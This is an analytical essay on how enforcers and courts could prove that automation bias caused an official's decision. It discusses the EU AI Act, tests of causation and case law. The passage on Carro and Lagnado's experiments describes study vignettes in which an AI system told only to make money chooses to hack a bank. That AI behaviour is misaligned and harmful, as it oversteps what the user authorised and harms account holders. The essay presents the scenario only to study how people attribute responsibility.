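# Proving that automation bias caused a human decision: the counterfactual problem in enforcement

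## What automation bias is and what an enforcer would have to prove

A benefits official reviews claims using software that scores each claimant's risk of fraud. One claimant's score is too high because the software has counted the wages of another person with the same name. The official reads the score, looks through the file and stops the payments. The claimant falls behind on the rent. One obvious possible cause of the decision is automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Proving that it was the cause is difficult because it requires showing what the same official would have decided about the same claimant without the wrong score, and that decision never took place. Lawyers and philosophers call this a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one stated thing had been different.

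In this case, the software produces a faulty recommendation, meaning an output that is wrong or discriminatory whatever anyone does with it. The official is the overseer, whose job is to check the output and who can depart from it. By letting the score take effect, the official commits an oversight failure, and the claimant loses the money. Much of this can be documented. A bank statement and a landlord's letter can show that the stopped payments led to the arrears, and an auditor can trace the other person's wages through the software. There is far less evidence of what happened between the official reading the score and signing the decision.

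The example is an ordinary one. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples on the EU's AI Act, describes a tool that flags benefit applications for possible fraud before a human case handler takes over. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The Act's main design and oversight duties apply to this category. Annex III of the Act, as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also includes systems that authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" benefits. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that flagged childcare benefit applicants for further checks using criteria that included nationality, and a national scandal followed.

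### What counts as automation bias

Researchers first identified automation bias in cockpit crews. The definition still in wide use comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on what the machine shows them instead of checking for themselves. The AI Act defines the bias more briefly as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find that wording convenient for lawyers but scientifically simplified. They add that psychologists understand the phenomenon mainly as a matter of attention, which depends on factors such as tiredness, workload, training and screen layout.

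In this field, "bias" can also mean a flaw in the software's output, such as giving foreign nationals higher scores for no good reason. That flaw would exist even if no human ever looked at the score, whereas automation bias lies in how the official treats the output. Each can occur without the other. An official may defer to an even-handed tool that has picked up a wrong record, or may spot a discriminatory score and reject it. The two can also combine. The public lawyers Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe a Dutch experiment in which participants followed a low score for a teacher more readily when the teacher's name suggested a negatively stereotyped minority.

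France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), contrasts blind acceptance of a system's suggestions with "aversion bias", their rejection on principle. An enforcer therefore cannot infer that an official deferred to a score just because it was on the screen. A 2012 review of 74 papers found automation bias to be fairly robust across fields such as aviation and healthcare. Yet in three later Dutch studies of public-sector decisions, including the one about teachers' names, participants were no more likely to follow a number from an algorithm than the same number from a human expert. Kazim and Tomlinson conclude that automation bias could well arise in public administration, but that nobody can presume it from the presence of an automated system.

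Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of mistake. An error of commission occurs when someone follows wrong advice, as the benefits official did. An error of omission occurs when someone misses a problem because the system failed to flag it. Suppose the agency's software is also meant to alert the official whenever a claimant sends in new evidence, but it fails to do so. The official, who has come to wait for the alerts, never opens the payslip that would have cleared the claimant. To prove what caused an error of commission, the enforcer can ask what the official would have decided without a specific output. For an error of omission, the enforcer must imagine an alert that never appeared and then guess how the official would have responded.

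Automation bias can occur even when a recommendation is not faulty. Kazim and Tomlinson describe officials who make mistakes with accurate output, either by giving it all the weight and overlooking other relevant information, or by using it for a decision it was never meant to support. If the agency bought its scores to choose claimants for an interview, and an official uses a correct score to stop someone's payments, the official has over-relied on the score even though it was not faulty.

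Conversely, the official might read the whole file with care, find the other person's wages recorded there as well, and stop the payments on that ground. That is an oversight failure that followed a faulty recommendation, but automation bias did not cause it. Or the official might give the score only as much weight as its good track record deserved, and the score might happen to be wrong. In that case the score may have caused the decision without any over-reliance. Whether the score changed the decision is therefore a separate question from whether the official relied on it too much, and an enforcer may need to prove one, both or neither, depending on the kind of case.

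### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops and supplies a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the benefits agency. Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, particularly where the system informs decisions that people take. Other points in the same paragraph cover the overseer's ability to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. Point (b) therefore requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, but the Act does not expressly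 oblige anyone to reduce the bias itself.

The deployer's duty is in Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Automation bias does not appear in that paragraph, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that the paragraph includes a duty to raise awareness of the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes.

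Breach of either duty can lead to a fine. Under the amended text of Article 99, in *Chapter XII* at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the maximum is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a benefits agency may face a fine in one country but not in another.

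None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that has its fraud software running before December 2027 and leaves its design largely unchanged may therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

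One reason for the delay was that the technical standards, which are supposed to spell out the duties in practical terms, were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month. The others were still in preparation, so for now a provider has little official guidance on what "enabling awareness" involves. Testing for it will not be simple either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists when overseers recognise automation bias among the questions that still lack a clear standard.

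### Three kinds of case and what each must show

The burden of proof determines which party loses if a fact stays unproved. If the judge has heard everything and still cannot tell whether the score changed the official's decision, the party with the burden loses on that point. The standard of proof is how sure the court must be. In an English civil case, the fact must be more likely than not, while courts in Germany and some other countries start from the stricter requirement that the judge be convinced.

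The usual starting point for causation is the but-for test, under which X caused Y only if Y would not have happened without X. In the example, the wrong score caused the official to stop the payments only if the official would have kept paying without it. Suppose the file also held a large deposit that the claimant had never explained, and the official would have stopped the payments over that alone. Under the test, the score then did not cause the decision, even if the official relied on it heavily.

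How much of this an enforcer needs depends on what the enforcer is after.

To fine a provider or deployer, the supervisory authority must prove a breach of duty, but not that anyone suffered harm. In principle, it could fine a software company whose design and instructions did nothing to make overseers aware of over-reliance, even if no official had yet made a mistake. Causation can still matter in two ways. First, Article 99 requires authorities to consider the consequences of the breach, including the number of people affected and the damage to them, when they decide on a fine and its size. Second, an actual instance of automation bias can be evidence of the breach itself, as Laux and Ruschemeier argue. They consider the objection that a provider need only make awareness possible, and so is not responsible for what the official actually had in mind. They reject it because Article 14 requires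 oversight to be effective. If the objection is right, an authority could settle most cases by examining the software and its instructions, without investigating anyone's state of mind.

A claimant who asks a court to review a decision and set it aside must show that the official reached it unlawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson identify several existing grounds in English law that might cover automation bias, although the courts had not yet applied them to it when the two were writing. An official who looks only at the system's score may have ignored a relevant consideration. One who follows the score without reflection may have fettered their discretion by giving up a judgement the law required them to make. One who never checks the facts behind the score may have breached the duty of inquiry.

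In the easier cases, the court does not have to decide why the official made the mistake. If the official ignored the claimant's payslips, the court may overturn the decision whether the official relied on the score or simply rushed. The harder cases depend on proving automation bias itself, for instance where everyone with a high score gets an adverse decision and a claimant argues that officials have stopped thinking for themselves. The court then needs data on patterns of decisions, which the agency may not have collected or published. The but-for question can also return when the court considers a remedy. In England and Wales, a court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error, so the agency has a reason to argue that the official would have stopped the payments regardless.

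**A claim for damages.** The claimant seeks compensation from the agency or the software company. The AI Act does not itself create a right to damages, so the claim must rest on other law, mostly national liability law. The claimant must usually prove the wrongful act or the defect, the loss, and the causal link between them, and the but-for test matters most here. Someone who sues over the wrong score must show that the official would otherwise have kept paying. They need not show automation bias, since a score that misled a perfectly careful official would have caused the same loss. Someone who sues over the lack of a warning about over-reliance must also show that the official would have read the warning and, because of it, treated the score differently.

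Laux and Ruschemeier explain why a party that does need to prove automation bias will find it difficult. Legal proceedings usually concern one oversight failure, while psychologists establish a bias from many observations, mostly experimental. It is therefore rarely possible to tell from a single decision whether automation bias influenced it, and re-enacting the decision under test conditions would probably be too expensive and slow.

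## What it means for a recommendation to cause a human decision

Even if a re-enactment were cheap and quick, someone would have to decide what the official sees in place of the wrong score, and that choice can determine the result. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the legal philosopher Michael Moore treats this as a general weakness of the but-for test. In his example, a sailor drowns after someone has negligently destroyed the ship's life preserver. A court applying the test must imagine the voyage without that act, but the test doesn't specify what happens instead. The preserver might have been ready to use, or heavy seas might have wrecked it anyway.

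### Three comparisons

"Would the official have decided otherwise?" has the same gap, and there are at least three ways to fill it.

In the no-score comparison, the official decides without the software. This measures the effect of having the tool at all, so it suits a claimant who argues that the agency had no right to score people. The meaning of "no score" depends on how the agency uses scores. If every claim goes to an official, it means that the official reads the file unaided. If the agency uses scores to choose which files to open, it may mean that nobody reads the file.

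The correct-score comparison tests whether the faulty recommendation caused the decision. In it, the official sees the score the software would have produced without the other person's wages, and everything else stays the same, including any habit of trusting the software.

The unbiased-official comparison tests the effect of automation bias by keeping the wrong score on the screen but assuming that the official gives it no more weight than it deserves.

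The answers can differ. In each case below, the official saw the wrong score and stopped the payments.

| The case | No score | Correct score | Wrong score, unbiased official |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official never opened the payslips, which would have cleared the claimant | Payments continue | Payments continue | Payments continue |
| The payslips were missing from the file, and the software had a good track record | Payments continue | Payments continue | Payments stop |
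| The error raised the score from 85 to 92, and the official stops payments to everyone above 80 without reading further | Payments continue | Payments stop | Payments continue |
| The file held a suspicious deposit, but a low score would have reassured the official | Payments stop | Payments continue | Payments stop |

When the payslips are missing, the faulty score causes the decision but automation bias does not, because a careful official would also have stopped the payments. When an error raises the score from 85 to 92, automation bias causes the decision and the error does not. The official would have treated a score of 85 the same way, but would have decided differently if they had looked beyond the number. In the suspicious deposit case, the answer depends on whether we compare the decision with one made without a score or one made with the correct score. The claimant would have lost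 the money if the agency had no software, but would have kept it if the software had worked.

The comparison a court should use depends on what the defendant did wrong. Moore describes a version of the but-for test in which the court removes only the wrongful aspect of an act and leaves the rest in place. In one old American case, a speeding train reached a spot just as a tree fell there. The accident would not have happened if the train had not run at all. But the negligence was the speeding, and the tree would have missed the train at any other speed, including a faster one, so arguably the speeding itself was not necessary to the accident.

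A claimant who sues the software company over the other person's wages should therefore ask for the correct-score comparison. One who sues the agency for leaving its officials untrained needs a comparison with what a trained official would have decided. This is close to the unbiased-official comparison, but training might have reduced the bias without removing it. The claimant with the missing payslips could win a case about the wrong score and lose one about automation bias on the same facts.

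### Hard cases for the but-for test

Even with the comparison fixed, the but-for test gives odd answers in some situations that are likely to be common in a benefits office.

The score fails the test if the official would have stopped the payments over the unexplained deposit alone. That seems right if the official read about the deposit and decided on that ground, but wrong if the official saw the score, stopped the payments and never reached the page with the deposit on it. Lawyers call the second case pre-emption. Moore illustrates it with a fire that burns down a house shortly before another fire reaches the same spot. The house would have burned down either way, but Anglo-American courts hold only the person who caused the first fire responsible.

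Courts can sometimes repair the test by asking whether the score caused the payments to stop when they did. If the official would otherwise have found the deposit at the annual review in June, a wrong score in March caused the payments to stop three months early. A court can measure that loss as three months of payments.

Suppose a colleague's note also calls the claimant unreliable, and the official believes both the note and the score, either of which would have been enough for the decision. Removing only one would not change the decision, so by the but-for test neither caused it, although something plainly did. This problem is called overdetermination. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who wrote an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, compares it to two huntsmen who independently shoot the same person at the same moment. He finds it intuitively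 clear that each is responsible for the death.

Courts generally agree about the huntsmen, but they are less consistent about failures to act, which many oversight cases involve. Suppose the software company wrote no warning about over-reliance, and the agency never passes such warnings on to its officials. Each party can say that its own omission made no difference, the company because no official would have seen a warning, and the agency because it had no warning to pass on. According to Moore, Anglo-American courts mostly hold neither party liable in cases of this type, even where both had a duty to act.

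The score may also have merely confirmed a hunch. Suppose the official disliked the tone of the claimant's letter and suspected fraud before seeing the score. If the official had already decided to stop the payments, the score changed nothing. If the hunch alone would have led only to a phone call, the but-for test counts the score as a cause of the stopped payments. The test works well enough here, but evidence is a problem because the official may later be unable to say how firm the suspicion was before the score confirmed it.

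Finally, the score may only have determined which file the official opened. The official might never see the score, read the file carefully and stop the payments because of the deposit. The wrong score would still be a but-for cause of the decision, because the file would have stayed closed without it, even though the official did not rely on it when deciding.

This use of "cause" can seem too broad. Moore gives the example of a train delayed by its operator and then hit by a flood much later, further down the line. The delay is a but-for cause of the wreck, but most people would call the wreck a coincidence. File selection is different because sending a file for a fraud check makes a stop more likely, while delaying a train does not make a flood more likely to hit it.

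A court could instead limit liability by looking at the purpose of the rule the defendant broke. If the deposit showed fraud, the claimant has lost money they had no right to. If the official misread an innocent deposit, the claimant has suffered the kind of harm that accurate scoring is meant to prevent. If the software picked the file because of the claimant's nationality, the selection may be unlawful whatever the official found in the file.

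### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and later Richard Wright, developed a different test because they were dissatisfied with how overdetermination cases were handled. Under this test, which lawyers call by Wright's abbreviation, NESS, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The event can therefore be a cause even if another set of conditions would also have produced the outcome.

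Suppose the agency's guidance tells officials to stop payments whenever a file shows at least two of three warning signs: a high score, a colleague's note and a missed appointment. The claimant's file shows all three. Without the score, two signs would remain and the payments would still stop. The same is true of the note and the appointment, so by the but-for test none of the three is a cause.

The score and the note satisfy the guidance without the missed appointment, so the pair is sufficient. The note alone would not satisfy it, so the score is a necessary part of that pair. The score therefore counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so do the note and the missed appointment.

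The test also sensibly rules out the deposit as a cause. The deposit could have stopped the payments only if the official had read about it, and the official never reached it, whereas every condition in the set containing the score was present.

A drawback of this approach is that, in the example with three signs, the software company may be liable for a loss that a correct score would not have prevented. Honoré reports one justification, that a party whose conduct was enough for the harm, or was part of what was enough, bears the risk of that harm even if it would have happened anyway. Someone who thinks compensation should put claimants in the position they would otherwise have been in is unlikely to accept this justification.

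The test is also difficult to apply to people, because calling a set of conditions sufficient requires a general rule connecting such conditions with such outcomes. The guidance supplied one in the example, but few officials decide by counting warning signs. According to Honoré, critics of the test object that reliable generalisations of this kind are practically confined to inorganic physical processes, and that human decisions do not follow settled patterns. The objection is weaker for an agency that ties its officials closely to written rules, though tighter rules also leave less for an overseer to oversee.

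Some courts avoid the search for a sufficient set by asking only whether something contributed substantially to the outcome.

### Proving influence through a person's reasons

Hart and Honoré treated human decisions differently. They held that when one person induces another to act, by a threat, a lie or advice, the connection depends on the second person's reasons for acting. To prove that a colleague's advice induced the official to stop the payments, a claimant would show that the official knew of the advice, understood it and acted at least partly because of it. The claimant would not have to establish a general law about how officials respond to advice.

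It would also be unnecessary to prove that the official would have decided differently without the recommendation. As Honoré points out, many reasons bear on a decision, and it is sometimes impossible to be sure that removing one would have changed it. We may know only that the reasons together were enough for the person who decided.

This approach is attractive for cases about automated recommendations. Although a score has no intention to persuade, an official can treat it as a reason, just as a driver treats a low fuel gauge reading as a reason to stop. If the decision letter cites a high risk score, the claimant has good evidence that the score was one of the official's reasons.

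Automation bias fits less well, because an official affected by it may not notice the bias. How badly it fits depends on what the official failed to notice.

Officials often know that the score affected their decision but don't notice how much it did, or how little checking they did alongside it. On this view, an official's reasons can still prove that the score influenced the decision. They cannot prove automation bias, because a careful official and an over-reliant one would both say "I took the score into account." They also do not show what an unbiased official would have done with the same recommendation.

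The view is harder to defend when the official does not count the score as a reason at all. Suppose the high score makes an ordinary deposit look suspicious, and the official stops the payments and sincerely gives the deposit as the reason. On a strict reading of Hart and Honoré, the score did not induce the decision, because it was not one of the official's reasons for acting. Yet if the score had been lower, the official might not have questioned the same deposit.

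A defender of this view could reply that the score still worked through the official's reasons, by making one of them seem stronger than it was. That is plausible, but the view then loses its main practical advantage, which was that the official's honest account could settle the matter. The claimant now has to use other evidence to show how the official would have read the deposit next to a different score, which is the counterfactual question again. So the appeal to reasons can replace the but-for test only for influence the official was aware of, and much of what makes automation bias a distinct problem is influence the official was not aware of.

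### The official's act as a break in the chain

A software company might accept that its score was a but-for cause of the decision and still deny liability, arguing that the official was free to reject the score and so the decision was the official's alone. This argument has a legal basis in Hart and Honoré's general rule, described in course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, that a later voluntary act usually limits how far back causation goes. Under this rule, what follows the act is not a consequence of the earlier event, even if it would not have happened without that event.

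A later voluntary act breaks the causal chain only under certain conditions. If every such act did, nobody would ever be liable for bad advice. According to Moore, Anglo-American law requires, among other things, that the later person act independently of any motive the defendant supplied and free of threats, natural necessity and the pressure of a legal duty. That person must also be seriously at fault for the harm, usually because they intended it or were reckless about it. Negligence is not enough.

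The benefits official seems to fail several of these conditions. The wrong score supplied the motive for stopping the payments. The official meant to stop them but believed the claimant was a fraudster, and so was at most careless about whether that was true. The official may also have felt bound by a duty to protect public money. By contrast, an official who knew the score was wrong and used it as a pretext to punish a disliked claimant would very probably break the chain of causation. An intermediate case is an official who ignored repeated warnings that the software was mixing up people with the same name, which a court might call reckless.

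Legal systems draw this line in different ways. Under the "adequate cause" theory, long orthodox in German civil law, an event is a cause only if it significantly raised the probability of the outcome. A high fraud score easily meets that condition because it is designed to make intervention more likely. Critics who reject the idea of a broken causal chain would rather ask openly who should bear the risk of a later mistake. Honoré gives the example of a motorist who injures a pedestrian, whom the hospital then treats wrongly. These critics think a court should ask whether the hospital alone ought to bear the risk of bad treatment, rather than whether the treatment was abnormal enough to cancel the motorist's responsibility.

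On either approach, a provider under the AI Act would struggle to argue that an overseer's over-reliance on the output was an extraordinary event that nobody could have expected, because Article 14 requires the provider to design for that tendency.

### The Commission's argument in recital 15

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) is a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove claims based on fault. Recital 15, one of its opening explanatory paragraphs, excludes claims where a human assessed the situation and then acted, while the AI system "only provided information or advice".

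1. Special rules of proof are justified only where AI makes a claim harder to prove than it would be without AI.
2. AI makes causation harder to prove when its output stands between a person's fault and the damage, because the system may be too opaque to show how the fault led to the output.
3. Where the system only advises, its output does not stand between the human act and the damage. The human act comes afterwards.
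4. A claimant can therefore trace the damage to a human act without explaining how the system works.
5. Proving causation is then no harder than in a case without AI, so special rules are unnecessary.

The argument is strongest when the claimant sues the agency for the official's own decision. The official stopped the payments, the rent went unpaid, and both facts are documented. If the decision was careless, it makes little difference whether the official was careless with a risk score or with a colleague's memo. The claimant does not need to examine the software. Courts have long dealt with people who act on bad information, and they have not usually needed a special rule for each new source of it.

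There are also policy reasons for the exclusion. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a paper for the German think tank cep, think it is appropriate partly because a person can be held liable in these cases. They add that it encourages the use of systems that are still imperfect and improving, and that it does not release people from responsibility for their own decisions.

But the third premise is true only of the official's act. If the claimant sues the software company, the fault is the company's careless handling of wage records, which came before the score. The claimant must then prove that the careless handling led to the score, the score to the official's decision, and the decision to the unpaid rent. The opaque system is still in the middle of that chain, and the official adds another link to prove, so both make this claimant's case harder.

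In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, the legal scholar Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer (2025) makes a different objection. She accepts that it may well be possible to trace the damage to a human act, but thinks the victim's real problem is proving that the act breached a duty of care and that the damage would not have occurred if the person had respected that duty. Victims typically cannot see how the AI system works, how the official worked with it, or how the organisation around them operates. The objection applies even to the claim against the agency, where the Commission's argument looked strongest. A claimant may know that the official stopped the payments but not how long the official looked at the file or what training the agency had given.

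Mayrhofer draws on an earlier critique, Hacker's *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022). According to Mayrhofer, Hacker doubts that proof is equally difficult with and without AI, and warns that the influence of the human in the loop can be illusory. If an official approves whatever the software suggests, the human assessment exists mostly on paper.

Kullas and Harta partly defend the exclusion but raise the same worry about it. They note that people sometimes trust AI recommendations too much, and that a system that informs then differs only in name from one that decides. They point to a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Banks made the final decisions on loans, but SCHUFA's score played such a "determining role" that the court treated the scoring itself as an automated decision under data protection law. Kullas and Harta infer that a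 provider could not have escaped the proposed directive just by telling its customers to treat the output as information, because a court would have had to look at what happened in practice.

That would have made automation bias an issue again at the start of the case. To decide whether the exclusion applied, the court would have had to ask how far the score determined the official's decision, a question the Commission had described as no harder than usual. Recital 15 is therefore persuasive about a claim that a person made a careless decision, but much less so about a claim that a recommendation or poor oversight led them to make it. Even without the exclusion, the proposal, which the Commission abandoned in 2025, would have given the benefits claimant limited help. Its causal presumption covered the link from fault to output, so the claimant would still have had to prove that the output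 led to the damage.

### How ordinary people judge these cases

Judges often say that causation is a matter of common sense, and Hart and Honoré set out to describe the ordinary person's concept of it. Moore doubts that common opinion should decide who is responsible. Still, if judges rely on intuition, it matters what people's intuitions are when a human and an AI system both contribute to a harm.

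Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this in five online experiments with participants from the UK and the US. Participants read a story in which a person and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They rated the person and the AI system from 0 to 100 for causal responsibility, blame and ability to foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the hacking would have been without each one's contribution, which is close to asking the but-for question.

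When a user asked an AI system only to make money quickly and the system chose to hack a bank, participants rated the system as more causal, at about 80 to the user's 42. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, they rated the user as more causal, at about 82 to the system's 62, even though the system carried out the hacking in both stories. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw a system following orders as having little autonomy.

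The experiment closest to the benefits case swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human acted on it. When the AI told the person to hack the bank, participants rated the person's causal role in the low 80s and the AI's in the mid-50s. When the AI only told the person to make money and the person chose hacking, the person's rating rose to over 90 and the AI's fell to under 30. Participants evidently judged humans who followed an AI's instructions differently from AIs that followed a human's.

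In the story where the AI ordered the hacking, participants' answers to the but-for question did not differ significantly between the AI and the person, yet they still called the person the greater cause of the harm. A judge with similar intuitions might accept that the payments would have continued without the wrong score but still regard the official as the real cause. That would help a claimant who sues the agency and hurt one who sues the software company.

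Another experiment may help the second claimant. Carro and Lagnado added the system's developer to the story, either as a company that released the system despite knowing it could attack banks or as one that skipped the safety tests. Participants gave the developer a causal rating of around 80 in both versions. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the human user, most clearly where the user had only asked for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI.

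It is uncertain how far these results apply to officials, because anyone who hacks a bank knows that it is wrong, while the benefits official believed that stopping the payments was right. Carro and Lagnado cite research by Reuter and colleagues in which people's tendency to favour the later cause almost disappeared when the earlier person had broken a norm and the later one had not. By that pattern, people may trace the stopped payments past a diligent official to the company that mixed up the wages, but they are less likely to do so if the official never opened the file.

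## Deciding what the unbiased decision would have been

To compare the official with an unbiased one, a court has to know how much weight the score deserved. An official with nothing else to go on should usually follow software whose scores are right 95 times in 100, but would be careless to follow scores that are right half the time. The agency can only find out how accurate the scores are by comparing past ones with the right answers, which computer scientists call the ground truth. Laux and Ruschemeier see the same difficulty in a single case, because calling a decision biased presupposes some idea of the unbiased one.

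A claimant can avoid this problem by alleging only that the wrong score changed the decision, because a court can compare the actual decision with the one the correct score would have led to without determining which was right.

### Decisions with a checkable answer

A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and a bank can see whether a borrower repaid a loan, though it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In the benefits case, payroll records can show whose wages the software counted, but not whether an unexplained deposit justified stopping the payments before anyone had asked the claimant about it. That depends on how the agency should weigh public money against the claimant's rent. Decisions about hiring, asylum and sentencing involve much more of this weighing.

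When answers can be checked, researchers can measure how well an overseer catches errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory, which separates two influences on whether a person reports an error. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the evidence they perceive.

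Suppose two officials each review 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong. The first official challenges 60 of the wrong scores and 90 of the 900 correct ones. The second challenges 30 of the wrong scores and 18 of the correct ones. The usual measure of sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong scores challenged, F is the share of correct scores challenged, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. That gives 0.25 + 1.28 for the first official and −0.52 + 2.05 for the second, or about 1.53 for both. The second official is just as good at telling wrong scores from correct ones, but wants more evidence before challenging a score.

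That reluctance could be automation bias, or it could be sensible if each challenge takes an hour and most are pointless. To decide which, someone has to say how many wasted hours one caught error would justify. Nobody could have worked out either official's figures without knowing which 100 scores were wrong.

### A shortlist that fails one standard and may pass another

Langer and colleagues regard detecting inaccurate outputs as the straightforward case. A researcher must choose a standard of fairness before measuring how well someone detects unfair outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues to show how much depends on that choice.

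A provider sells a tool that selects candidates for job interviews. Its documentation states that the tool should select candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), so the shortlist is unfair by the provider's own standard.

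If ten women and ten men apply and an employer invites three women and four men, the women's invitation rate is 75% of the men's. Inviting one more woman would raise that ratio to 100%, so with four men invited, the 80% threshold in effect requires at least as many women as men. Chance could also easily explain the gap. If the employer drew seven of the twenty names at random, three or fewer would be women exactly half the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, and 300 women and 400 men invited, the ratio would still be 75%, but a random draw of 700 names would include so few women less than once in 100,000 attempts.

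The 80% figure resembles the "four-fifths rule" in American discrimination law, which compares selection rates in the same way. Raghavan and Kim (2026) write in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that many efforts to make algorithms fair refer to the rule as a measure of legal compliance. In the example, though, the provider chose its own threshold, and the same shortlist would have passed at 70%.

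The employer, as deployer, may find good reasons for choosing each of the seven candidates and conclude that the process was fair despite the ratio. A court would apply EU discrimination law, which according to Laux and Ruschemeier has relied less on statistics to establish an initial case of discrimination and more on context and judicial intuition. They add that the overseer is not bound by the provider's measure, because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A recruiter who approves the shortlist may therefore have accepted an unfair output by the provider's standard but made a sound decision by the employer's, and would not know the court's view until it gave judgment.

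The ratio is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a verdict. A recruiter who sees 75% and approves the list without looking further has overseen it badly, even if the list turns out to be fair. But a recruiter who approves candidates one at a time may never see a ratio. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assigns the task of monitoring group fairness to a separate layer of oversight that works with data from many decisions. It would be odd to accuse such a recruiter of over-reliance for missing a pattern that only someone in that layer could see.

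Two respectable standards sometimes require opposite decisions from an overseer. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. Critics object that it wrongly labels black offenders as likely reoffenders more often than it does white offenders. Judges could reduce that difference by interpreting the same score differently depending on the offender's race. Many people think this would be unfair to white offenders if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group. A judge who simply follows the score therefore relies on it too much by the critics' standard, but treats offenders correctly by the calibration standard.

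### Judicial decisions

Laux and Ruschemeier go further about judicial decisions, arguing that no ground truth exists outside legal procedure and that the only way to assess the result of one legal procedure is to hold another. Suppose a judge consults a sentencing tool and imposes four years, and an appeal court reduces the sentence to three. Three years is now the correct sentence because a court with the authority to decide has decided it, and a higher court could restore the four. No measurement could show that three was correct all along. Someone who claims that the tool biased the first judge can offer only another judge's decision as the unbiased one, and the second judge may also have seen the tool's score.

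This argument is more convincing about the outcome of a case than about its underlying facts. DNA evidence may later show whether a man convicted of burglary broke into the house. Asylum decisions also depend partly on facts, such as whether the applicant would face persecution at home, but if the state grants protection, nobody will observe what would have happened had the applicant returned. Even when the facts are known, they rarely determine the whole decision. Proof that the wages belonged to someone else would show that the benefits claimant's score was wrong, but officials could still disagree about the deposit.

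### Asking what a competent overseer would have decided

A court could instead ask what a competent overseer would have decided, without claiming there was one right answer or reconstructing what this particular official would have done. English negligence law already uses a version of this approach in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (House of Lords, 1997). *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, sets out the reasoning.

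Patrick Bolitho was two years old and in hospital with breathing difficulties. He twice turned white and struggled for breath, and each time the staff called the senior paediatric registrar, Dr Horn. Neither she nor a deputy came. Half an hour after the second episode he had a cardiac arrest and suffered severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority accepted that Dr Horn should have come or sent someone. Inserting a tube into his airway before the cardiac arrest would have prevented it, but it remained in question whether anyone who came would have done so.

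The trial judge first asked what Dr Horn would have done if she had come. If she would have inserted the tube, Patrick's side would win, whether or not every competent doctor would have done the same. He found, on her own evidence, that she would not have. He then asked whether leaving Patrick without a tube would have been contrary to accepted medical practice. If so, Patrick's side would still win, because Dr Horn could not escape liability by showing that she would have made a second negligent mistake.

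Five experts who testified for Patrick thought any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, at least after the second episode. Three who testified for the health authority thought it would have been inappropriate. The judge held that it was not his place to choose between distinguished and truthful experts, so the claim failed, and the House of Lords upheld his decision.

In the benefits case, the official who never opens the payslips is like the doctor who never attended the patient. A court following *Bolitho* would start with what this official would have done after reading them. If the official would have kept paying, the claimant has proved causation. If the official would have stopped the payments anyway, the claimant can still succeed by showing that no competent official who had read the payslips would have done so. The comparison with *Bolitho* is only an analogy, since a claimant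 would first have to establish that the agency owed them a duty of care.

The competent-overseer standard has a clear advantage when the official is the only witness to their own thinking. In *Bolitho*, the finding about what Dr Horn would have done rested on her own evidence, and one appeal judge, Lord Justice Simon Brown, thought the trial judge had been wrong to accept it. Under this standard, experienced caseworkers can say what a competent official would do without knowing what this one was thinking.

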